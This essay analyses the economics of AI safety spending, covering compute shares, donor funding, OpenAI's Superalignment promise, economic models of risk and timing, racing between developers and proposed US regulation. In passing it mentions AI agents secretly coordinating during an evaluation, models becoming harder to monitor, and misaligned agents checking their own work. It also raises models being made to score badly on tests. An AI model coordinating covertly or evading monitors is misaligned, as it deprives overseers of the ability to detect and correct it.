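Public computers could support some safety research, but the leading developers have far more compute and usually see their models' failures first. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Its main competitors don't seem to have published a comparable figure.

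### What companies, donors and governments spend

Anthropic didn't give a dollar figure for the 6 per cent of research compute that went to safety. Its total operating costs were about $17.6 billion in the third quarter. If half of that was research compute, which is only a guess, safety took roughly $0.5 billion a quarter, or $2 billion a year. Salaries would add to that. Anthropic says that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so the share doesn't measure the total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

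The main philanthropic funders gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025, most of it from the foundation Coefficient Giving, and they expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some grants twice, and part of the money pays for policy work, courses or biosecurity. Governments spend less. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies of its kind, has received about £66 million a year.

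The donors' $1.8 billion is about 0.2 per cent of what the nine big cloud companies will invest in 2026. The developers' own share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If they used half, used 73 per cent of that for purposes other than serving customers, and devoted 6 per cent of that portion to safety, safety research would get about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic emphasises safety more than most of its competitors. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety.

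All these figures depend on what counts as safety. A team that teaches a model to say "I don't know" makes it safer and also easier to sell, and most companies would call that product development. Monitoring is another borderline case. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and starts monitoring half of the other 94. The monitoring uses 9.4 more units. If the company counts these as safety, its safety share rises from 6 to 14 per cent, even though it runs no extra experiments.

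Safety indices grade what companies do, not what they spend, so they don't solve this problem. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave all nine companies a D+ or lower for "existential safety", including six Fs. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that four of the nine didn't answer the institute's survey and that several of the graders have long worried about advanced AI. The low grades suggest that current methods are inadequate, but more money might not fix that.

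### Promises and proposals

In *Science* in 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and to make this comparable to their spending on making models more capable. The one-third figure is a judgement about priorities rather than a calculation of what the money would achieve.

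OpenAI had already made the best-known promise of this kind. In July 2023 it set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who said the team never got close to that. Managers also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI disbanded the remaining team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* report that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. OpenAI has since said that it promised the compute to safety work in general.

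The wording of the promise allowed OpenAI to give very little. It could have meant a fifth of the company's 2023 compute every year, or a fifth in total, spread over four years. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, the first reading would require only 2.5 per cent of it by the fourth year, and the second about 0.6 per cent. One of Kahn's sources said the team was never told whether most of the compute might come in the final year. If the promise allowed that, OpenAI hadn't broken it when it closed the team.

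Most of the commitments made in 2025 and 2026 don't specify percentages. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, promised a combined $25 billion for health and "AI resilience". In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, and said it wouldn't charge customers for the extra monitoring. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to let outside evaluators check its figures, including those on how it allocates compute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. These steps may be worth more than a broken promise of 20 per cent, but none of them obliges a company to spend a given share on safety research.

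Outsiders have proposed firmer rules. IFP, an American think tank, suggests shifting resources towards safety or towards wider use of existing models, but only if automated AI research passes a set level of risk. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts research on more capable models from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute and uses 51 per cent to serve customers, leaving 29 per cent for everything else, including safety.

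Enforcement might be easier for compute than for money. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Even so, Dean and Larsen think that a company trying to cheat could defeat a basic audit, and that a much stricter one would still have an error of about 6 per cent. That error hardly matters when checking a cut from 66 to 20 per cent, but it would make a 5 per cent minimum for safety almost impossible to enforce.

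Any increase in compute for safety research also means less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that gives 50 per cent of its compute to research on more capable models, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. Taking compute from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays better models, but gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. Gan finds that taking it from capability research involves a smaller loss if the company already puts more than about 64 per cent of its compute there. One leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers.

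In Gan's main scenario, customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would otherwise have received over 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Gan assumes that safety compute reliably produces useful knowledge, so these results aren't evidence that it does.

### Trading consumption for survival

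The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, asks how much a whole country should spend. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk that AI kills everyone, which comes at the end of a period of, say, ten years. They should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much in expected survival as it would have bought in consumption. That gives

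s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk.
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- δ is the risk of extinction.
- v is the value of the rest of a person's life, as a multiple of their consumption.

American government agencies value an average life at about $10 million, or 180 years of consumption. With η at 0.01 and a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 0.018, so Jones suggests spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

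His full model adds two assumptions about how well spending works. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. It drops to 5.9 per cent if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, and rises to 29.5 per cent if people also care modestly about future generations. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, but it was zero in a third of them. It also falls to zero if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline.

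These percentages look too high, because the cost would be more than twice the benefit. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years of income. In the model, this lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent, and a third of a percentage point of 180 years of consumption is worth only 0.6 years.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula measures the value of life in years but treats ten years of spending as a single period, and 180 years is only 18 such periods. The table shows the results of Jones's full model with 18 in place of 180 and all his other baseline assumptions unchanged.

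| Risk without spending | Best share of GDP, as published | Best share with matching units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | – | 8.3% |
| 10% | – | 15.8% |

Large spending is therefore justified only if the risk is higher, or the research more effective, than Jones assumed. Many experts put the risk higher. In a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

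The zero results shouldn't reassure anyone much, because the assumption about effectiveness is also a guess. With matching units, Jones's simpler formula gives 0.18 per cent of GDP, or about $50 billion a year for the United States, which is still far more than anyone spends on AI safety. The result is positive because the formula holds η fixed, while in the full model η shrinks towards zero along with spending. The two versions therefore differ in what they assume the first few billion dollars would achieve, which nobody has measured.

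If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Another $34 billion of safety research would then break even if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by one in 100,000. Half that reduction would justify only $17 billion, and research that achieved nothing would justify no spending, however large the risk. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue on similar grounds that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even if they give no weight to future generations.

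Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call present underinvestment "colossal" because they find that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid the risk. But their comparison assumes that the payment would remove the risk completely, which no safety researcher is offering to do.

A company that considers only its own losses would spend much less on safety. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Gordon and Loeb's 2002 result that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37 per cent of an expected loss on preventing it. For Anthropic's shareholders, a 1 per cent yearly chance of an accident that destroys the company is an expected loss of about $13 billion a year, so their limit would be $4.8 billion. The same chance of losing every American life is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Shareholders and the public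 could therefore want very different budgets for safety research even if they agreed on every fact about it.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Some developers argue that they have to build the most capable models to make them safe. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Events have partly supported this. Nobody could have used the models of 2022 to study 1,200 agents secretly coordinating during an evaluation, and Canale's results suggest that the problems that will matter most in large models can go unseen in small ones.

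But different kinds of safety research need very different things.

| Research | Models it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and formal proofs | None, or any good current model | People |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a network) | Small or older models first, then large ones to confirm the results | People and some compute |
| Training that changes behaviour | A capable model whose parameters researchers can change | People |
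| Testing and monitoring agents | The newest models | Inference |
| Checking whether a method works at larger sizes | A series of models up to the largest | Training compute |

Anthropic's work on ethical dilemmas, which falls in the third row, needed only an older model and very little text. Research in the fourth row needs access to the newest models, but researchers don't have to build them, as METR's evaluations show. However, the company that built a model can withdraw access to it.

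Only the last row comes close to requiring scaling, and even there researchers can often use models that companies have already trained for customers. Research that needs the best existing model doesn't necessarily need a better one. Safety researchers could spend years studying GPT-6.2 Astra, and its successor will probably bring new problems before they have solved the old ones.

Developers reasonably answer that competitors will build the successor anyway, and that a careful company without one would discover the successor's problems late. This is a good argument for having careful companies among the leaders, but it doesn't justify higher total investment by all of them. It is even weaker if each company's progress makes the others hurry.

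### Money, people or ideas?

The Superalignment team published one well-known paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. But a source familiar with its work told Kahn that a shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Elsewhere, the shortage may be of researchers. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a rough compilation, estimates that 2,000 to 3,500 people worldwide work full-time as AI safety researchers. Donors plan to triple their giving in a year, but the number of experienced researchers can't grow that fast, so some of the money will go to higher salaries or weaker projects.

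If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research compute from 6 per cent to a third, its safety researchers would have 5.5 times as much compute. But if their progress followed the formula that Tadepalli used for AI research in general, it would only slightly more than double unless the company also found more researchers. That is a reason to raise the share gradually, as researchers join. Gan's model supports raising it sooner, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer. A company could address both concerns by hiring and training safety researchers now and letting them claim compute as they find uses for it, which is roughly what OpenAI's managers refused to do.

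Good ideas are the hardest of the three to buy. Researchers got far better results by training Claude to give advice on dilemmas than by showing it good behaviour, and the improvement came from having a better idea. More researchers with more chips can try more things, but if methods like today's can't make current models safe, most of that effort will fail. This is one reason to fund a few very different approaches, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, even when their supporters have few results to show yet.

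AI may ease the shortage of safety researchers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, and companies could assign such agents to safety research as well. Extra compute would then provide researchers as well as experiments, which would greatly strengthen the case for spending a large share on safety. But somebody has to check what the agents do, and a misaligned agent would be a poor judge of its own alignment. According to IT之家, Anthropic's systems already flag about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further examination, and people review about 50 of them.

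## Is it better to invest now or to wait until the problems are solved?

Safety research takes time as well as money, so a company or government could delay spending on larger models until the research catches up. A small example shows what it might gain and lose by waiting.

A company can build a project for 100. It has a 40 per cent chance of working, in which case it pays 250, and otherwise it pays nothing. On average, building it now is worth

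0.4 × 250 − 100 = 0

The company could instead spend 20 on a trial that reveals whether the project will work, and spend the other 80 only if it will. The delay trims the prize to 225, but this plan is still worth

0.4 × (225 − 80) − 20 = 38

If a rival takes half of the original prize during the trial, the company can win only 125, and the plan is worth

0.4 × (125 − 80) − 20 = −2

If the project also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 150 to other people, building now is still worth 0 to the company but −15 to society.

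Much of the argument about timing is over the size of these numbers. If the project's chance of success were above 76 per cent, building now would be better than running the trial, because there would be little left to learn. If the trial gave the right verdict only 64 per cent of the time, the plan would be worth roughly nothing. The company can lose up to 48 per cent of the prize to rivals and delay before waiting becomes worse than building now.

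### The value of keeping a decision open

In the version without a rival, waiting is worth 38 more than building now. That difference is the option value, the value of keeping a decision open until more is known. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck (1994), gives the general theory for investments that are hard to reverse. Pindyck describes such an investment as "killing" an option, since the investor gives up the chance to decide later with better information. A project therefore has to be worth more than it costs before anyone should build it.

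In the standard version of the theory, the value of the finished project moves up and down at random. The investor should wait until it reaches

V = I × b / (b − 1)

where b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √[((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s²]

- I is the cost of the project.
- r is the interest rate on safe investments.
- s is the volatility, the typical yearly swing in the project's value.
- d is the share of the project's value that the investor loses by waiting a year.

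With an interest rate of 4 per cent, the formula gives:

| Volatility | Lost by waiting a year | Build when value is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 times the cost |
| 40% | 4% | 3.7 times the cost |
| 40% | 30% | 1.3 times the cost |

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that under reasonable assumptions it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost, which agrees with the first row. The returns on AI are very uncertain, which favours waiting, but a developer that waits also loses a lot. PitchBook estimates that at least half of a lead on benchmarks disappears within a year. If d is 50 per cent and volatility is 40 per cent, the required value falls to 1.2 times the cost. The investment is also partly reversible, because the owner of a data centre can switch its chips to other work, and this further weakens the case for waiting.

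Unsolved alignment problems make a project's value more uncertain, which should make investors more willing to wait, but only to the extent that they expect to pay for the failures.

The theory also assumes that useful information arrives during the wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have taught alignment researchers little, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently as agents. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the example, he is claiming that the trial has become accurate enough to be worth running. That is plausible after the incidents of 2026, but the information comes from research, and a pause without it would only reduce the payoff.

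### A model in which waiting costs trillions

Epoch AI reached almost the opposite conclusion with *GATE* (2025), a computer model of the world economy. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates work, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that give people the most valuable consumption over time.

The planner in Epoch AI's model puts more than 10 per cent of world output into computing, long before the money comes back. That is about 50 times the level when Epoch AI published the model. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts the best investment for 2025 alone at $25 trillion. Epoch AI now estimates real spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, which is still far less.

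This result depends heavily on the assumption that enough compute and innovation will eventually automate every task. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. If machines could do all of that work cheaply, bringing full automation forward by one year could be worth tens of trillions of dollars. The assumption is like setting the chance of success in the example to 100 per cent. Building now would then be worth 150 and waiting only 125, because there would be nothing to learn from the trial.

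Potlogea and Ho also tried a version of GATE in which the planner thinks there is an even chance that AI can never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks. This version also allowed for benefits that developers can't capture, a change that made little difference on its own. The initial investment fell from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still far above real spending.

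There are good reasons not to take the figure literally. GATE's default settings produce 23 per cent economic growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they accept that investors may know something the model leaves out. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists further omissions, including shortages of training data and competition between AI companies. Potlogea and Ho still see the results as some evidence that the world is investing too little. That seems a fair reply to anyone who is certain the spending is a bubble, but it doesn't help much in choosing between $1 trillion and $2 trillion.

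GATE also leaves out harm from AI, and Potlogea and Ho say their conclusion has to be weighed against that harm. If all future output is worth 25 times this year's, a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of roughly a quarter of this year's output, about as much as the planner invests. Adding that risk would undermine the case for hurrying if slower investment made AI safer, but not if the risk were the same however long people waited.

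Reliability, by contrast, affects the benefits. If a person still has to check every result, AI has only partly automated the task, and the planner's situation is closer to the case where automation stops at 30 per cent.

### Letting some sectors go first

A government can let some sectors of the economy adopt AI before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study staggered adoption of a technology while society learns how risky it is. They find that it is best to adopt the technology gradually, typically speeding up over time.

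Suppose a technology has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year. Each year without a disaster is then evidence that the technology is safe.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 4 | 6% |

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the models are dangerous, and that dangerous models have a 0.3 chance of causing a disaster each year. Suppose also that a year's use brings a benefit of 1 in any sector, while a disaster would cause a loss of 10 in office work, 20 in banking and 50 in hospitals. Office work can start at once, because its expected loss in the first year is 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6, which is less than the benefit. The expected loss would be 1.2 in banking and 3 in hospitals, so both should wait. Each year of use in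 offices without a disaster makes it less likely that the models are dangerous, and the expected loss falls below 1 after one such year for banks and four for hospitals.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster improvement can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. This happens when the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. A technology that will soon be much more powerful could also do much more harm, so it is more important to learn about the risk before depending on it.

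Companies adopt the technology at the wrong pace when they don't pay for all the damage it causes. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough. In the illustration, a tax high enough to keep the technology out of hospitals for four years would also keep it out of offices, where it is worth using immediately.

When the danger is misalignment, the weak point in the case for gradual adoption is the assumption that years without a disaster are good evidence of safety. If a dangerous system caused a disaster in only 5 per cent of years, perhaps because it misbehaved only in rare situations, four years without one would lower the probability that the system is dangerous from 20 per cent to just 17 per cent. Developers also replace their models every few months, and a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. Gradual adoption would then have to be very slow or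 rely on direct tests.

Slow adoption hurts anyone who has already built data centres, because the chips lose value while hospitals and banks wait. This is an argument against buying capacity far ahead of the uses that regulators are likely to allow.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers a starker choice. Suppose each year of using AI makes everyone 10 per cent richer but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached. The only choice is how long to accept the risk, unlike in Jones's later work on safety spending.

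Society should stop when

g = δ × v

- g is the growth that AI brings, here 10 per cent a year.
- δ is the yearly risk of extinction, here 1 per cent.
- v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It starts at 6 and rises as people get richer.

The left side is the consumption gained from another year of AI, and the right side is the expected loss of life. With these numbers, society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people as they get richer.

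| Attitude to extra consumption | Yearly risk | Years of use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is as welcome as the last | 1% | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| Each doubling is half as welcome as the last | 1% | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4% |
| Each doubling is as welcome as the last | 2% | 0 | unchanged | 0 |

The first row is hard to accept because few people would take a one in three chance of extinction for any amount of wealth. The second seems closer to how most people think, and it leads to far more caution. Doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent reduces the period of use from 40 years to zero, and nobody can currently measure the difference between those two risks.

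Better alignment would lower δ. In the second row, reducing the risk to 0.5 per cent before starting would extend the best period of use from 4.5 to 11 years and nearly quadruple the total gain. This leaves out losses from the delay itself, but it shows how much could be gained if waiting succeeded in lowering the risk.

The best argument for investing now is medical. Jones finds that people should accept much greater risks if AI would help them live longer, because longer lives and extinction are measured in the same unit. For example, someone who expects to live another 40 years, and could live another 80 with AI, would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of death if they cared only about their own expected years of life. Amodei illustrates the harm of delay with the case of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The argument is much weaker for anyone who also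 cares about future generations, because a delay would postpone cures for them, while extinction would prevent them from existing.

### Why companies buy before they know

Companies don't share a planner's concern for everyone's welfare, and they often have to decide whether to invest before they could learn much from a trial. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was a far greater risk than investing too much, partly because Google could use spare data centres for other things. Dario Amodei, by contrast, plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile.

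A standard rule for ordering stock explains how both could be right. A buyer should order up to the point where the chance of having too much equals

cost of a unit too few / (cost of a unit too few + cost of a unit too many)

Planning for the 10th percentile of demand makes sense if ordering one unit too many costs nine times as much as ordering one too few. That ratio is reasonable for a company that could go bankrupt from ordering too much. For Google, ordering too little may well cost more than ordering too much. Anthropic's caution has already cost it money, since it needed $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026.

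Contracts can preserve some of the value of waiting. If the company in the example had no rival, it would pay a supplier up to 38 to hold the capacity while it ran the trial. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX works partly like this, because either side can end it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon don't preserve that value, because it owes them regardless of what it learns.

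### Racing

Competition can make early investment sensible for each company even when it is wasteful for the companies as a group. Suppose two companies each have the project from the example in their own market, and a company that builds now takes half of a waiting rival's prize. If the rival waits and the project works, the early builder collects 250 + 125 = 375, so building early is worth 0.4 × 375 − 100 = 50.

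| | B waits | B builds now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 38 each | A gets −2, B gets 50 |
| A builds now | A gets 50, B gets −2 | 0 each |

A and B each do better by building now, whatever the other does. So both build now and get nothing, although they could have had 38 each if both had waited. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the present race for customers and investors' money is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Amodei also accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. The race is weaker, however, where customers are slow to switch, because a company that waits then loses much less than half of its market.

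Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help, but might not end the race. In the example, each early project causes an average of 15 in harm. A company that waits causes only 6, because it builds just 40 per cent of the time. If both had to pay these costs, racing against a patient rival would be worth 35 and waiting 32, so each would still be tempted. What happens depends on the expected harm from building now:

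- Below about 3, each company should race whatever the other does.
- Between about 3 and 20, a company should race only if the other waits.
- Above 20, each should wait whatever the other does.

The same reasoning applies to the United States and China, since a government bears much of the harm that a disaster does to its own citizens. If both governments believed the risk from their own projects was large, restraint would be in each one's interest even without a treaty. If either thought the risk was small, appeals to common safety would probably fail. Credible evidence about accidents could therefore encourage restraint more than promises would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes the White House's steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China.

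Amodei rejects a complete pause, mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be the first to build very powerful AI. This is a serious objection to stopping for ten years but a weaker one to stopping for a few months, because a country with a lead can use some of it for safety and still be ahead. How much it can use depends on the size of the lead and how well export controls on chips protect it.

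### Restraint by one company

A company that slows down alone avoids causing some accidents, but its customers can move to competitors whose models may be no safer. It could also lose the revenue that pays for its safety research.

Amodei argues that one company's good example can spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in it. In September, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Later that month, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, called for similar steps across the industry. This is some evidence that practices spread, although government involvement in the accord may have done more to spread them than Anthropic's example did. Giving evaluators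 access is also much easier for other companies to copy than a six-month delay.

Critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. Karpf points out that Anthropic is asking for a slower race while winning it. A slowdown that applied to every company could protect the leader, so Anthropic's request for one is weak evidence that it is sincere. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that a leaked bill Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers was much weaker than a rival proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He thinks the bill might even make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed.

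The doubts about motive don't settle whether the proposal is right. Anthropic's condition for a pause is that all the leading companies take part and can show they have slowed. The table above implies the same condition, because A should build now if it can't see whether B is waiting.

### Making expansion depend on safety

A company could keep investing but agree in advance to stop if its models fail certain tests. Suppose the trial also reveals the one project in ten that would cause harm, and the company drops it. The plan is then worth 0.4 × 0.9 × 145 − 20 = 32.2 to the company, compared with 38 if it ignores the danger. The company would need some outside pressure to accept the lower figure.

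The benefit to society depends on the size of the possible loss and the quality of the test.

| Plan | Worth to society if the loss is 150 | Worth to society if the loss is 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Trial without a safety test | 32.0 | −22.0 |
| Safety test that catches half of the dangerous projects | 32.1 | 5.1 |
| Safety test that catches all of them | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The safety condition turns a bad plan into a good one when the possible failures are very large, but it hardly matters for ordinary failures, because dropping a working project gives up almost as much as it saves. It therefore makes sense to attach such conditions to catastrophic risks and let customers and contracts deal with smaller ones, such as wrong invoices. A test that misses half of the dangers loses half of the benefit, so the finding that models are becoming harder to monitor weakens the case for all such conditions.

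The condition also has to apply before the company spends anything. At that point, giving up a project it would otherwise build immediately costs it nothing on average. Once it has spent the 100, the finished project is worth 0.4 × 250 = 100 on average, and the company's managers will be under far more pressure to find that it passed.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In an amended stock-market filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Acting on a forecast is sensible when the evidence might come too late. But the company raised its future commitments to $900.9 billion on the same day, so whatever extra precautions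 the threshold brought, it did not delay expansion.

Amodei wrote in June that safety advocates had so far focused on measures that "preserve optionality" or prepare for a fast reaction later. Long contracts with minimum payments work against that aim by making a later slowdown more expensive.

### Agreements and the law

If the companies could promise each other to wait, each could move from 0 to 38. But cartels also agree to hold back products, because this lets their members charge more for the ones they already sell. An authority therefore can't tell from higher profits alone whether an agreement is about safety, and so American antitrust law is very strict about agreements to limit output. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they would need government support.

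AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies in September over their leaders' public support for slowing down. A public statement is much weaker evidence of a conspiracy than a signed agreement, and no court has ruled that the leaders did anything wrong. Still, the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even talking about a slowdown.

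*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because an exemption broad enough to cover release dates could also protect an agreement to keep prices high. Companies can more safely agree on how to test for dangerous behaviour while each decides for itself what to build. Such an agreement would improve the trial in the example, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to skip it.

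A limit set by law avoids most of the problem, because companies that obey a regulator are not conspiring with each other. The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives outlined in November, goes furthest. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the bill would let CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on the inputs used to develop frontier models. CAISI could also require "meaningful human oversight", which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies, and developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

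The two kinds of limit would affect investors differently. A limit on inputs, such as training compute, would be easier to check and would leave companies free to use the same chips to serve customers, but it would also restrict harmless research. A limit on capabilities would address the real concern more directly, but regulators would need tests that still work on the newest models, and a company could deliberately make its models score badly.

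*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could go further. The proposal is a long way from becoming law. If Congress passed it, the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete would double five times in those 18 months. Even if the bill passed in January 2027, most of its limits would not begin until mid-2028, after the cloud companies had spent the $1.5 trillion that TrendForce expects them to invest in 2027.
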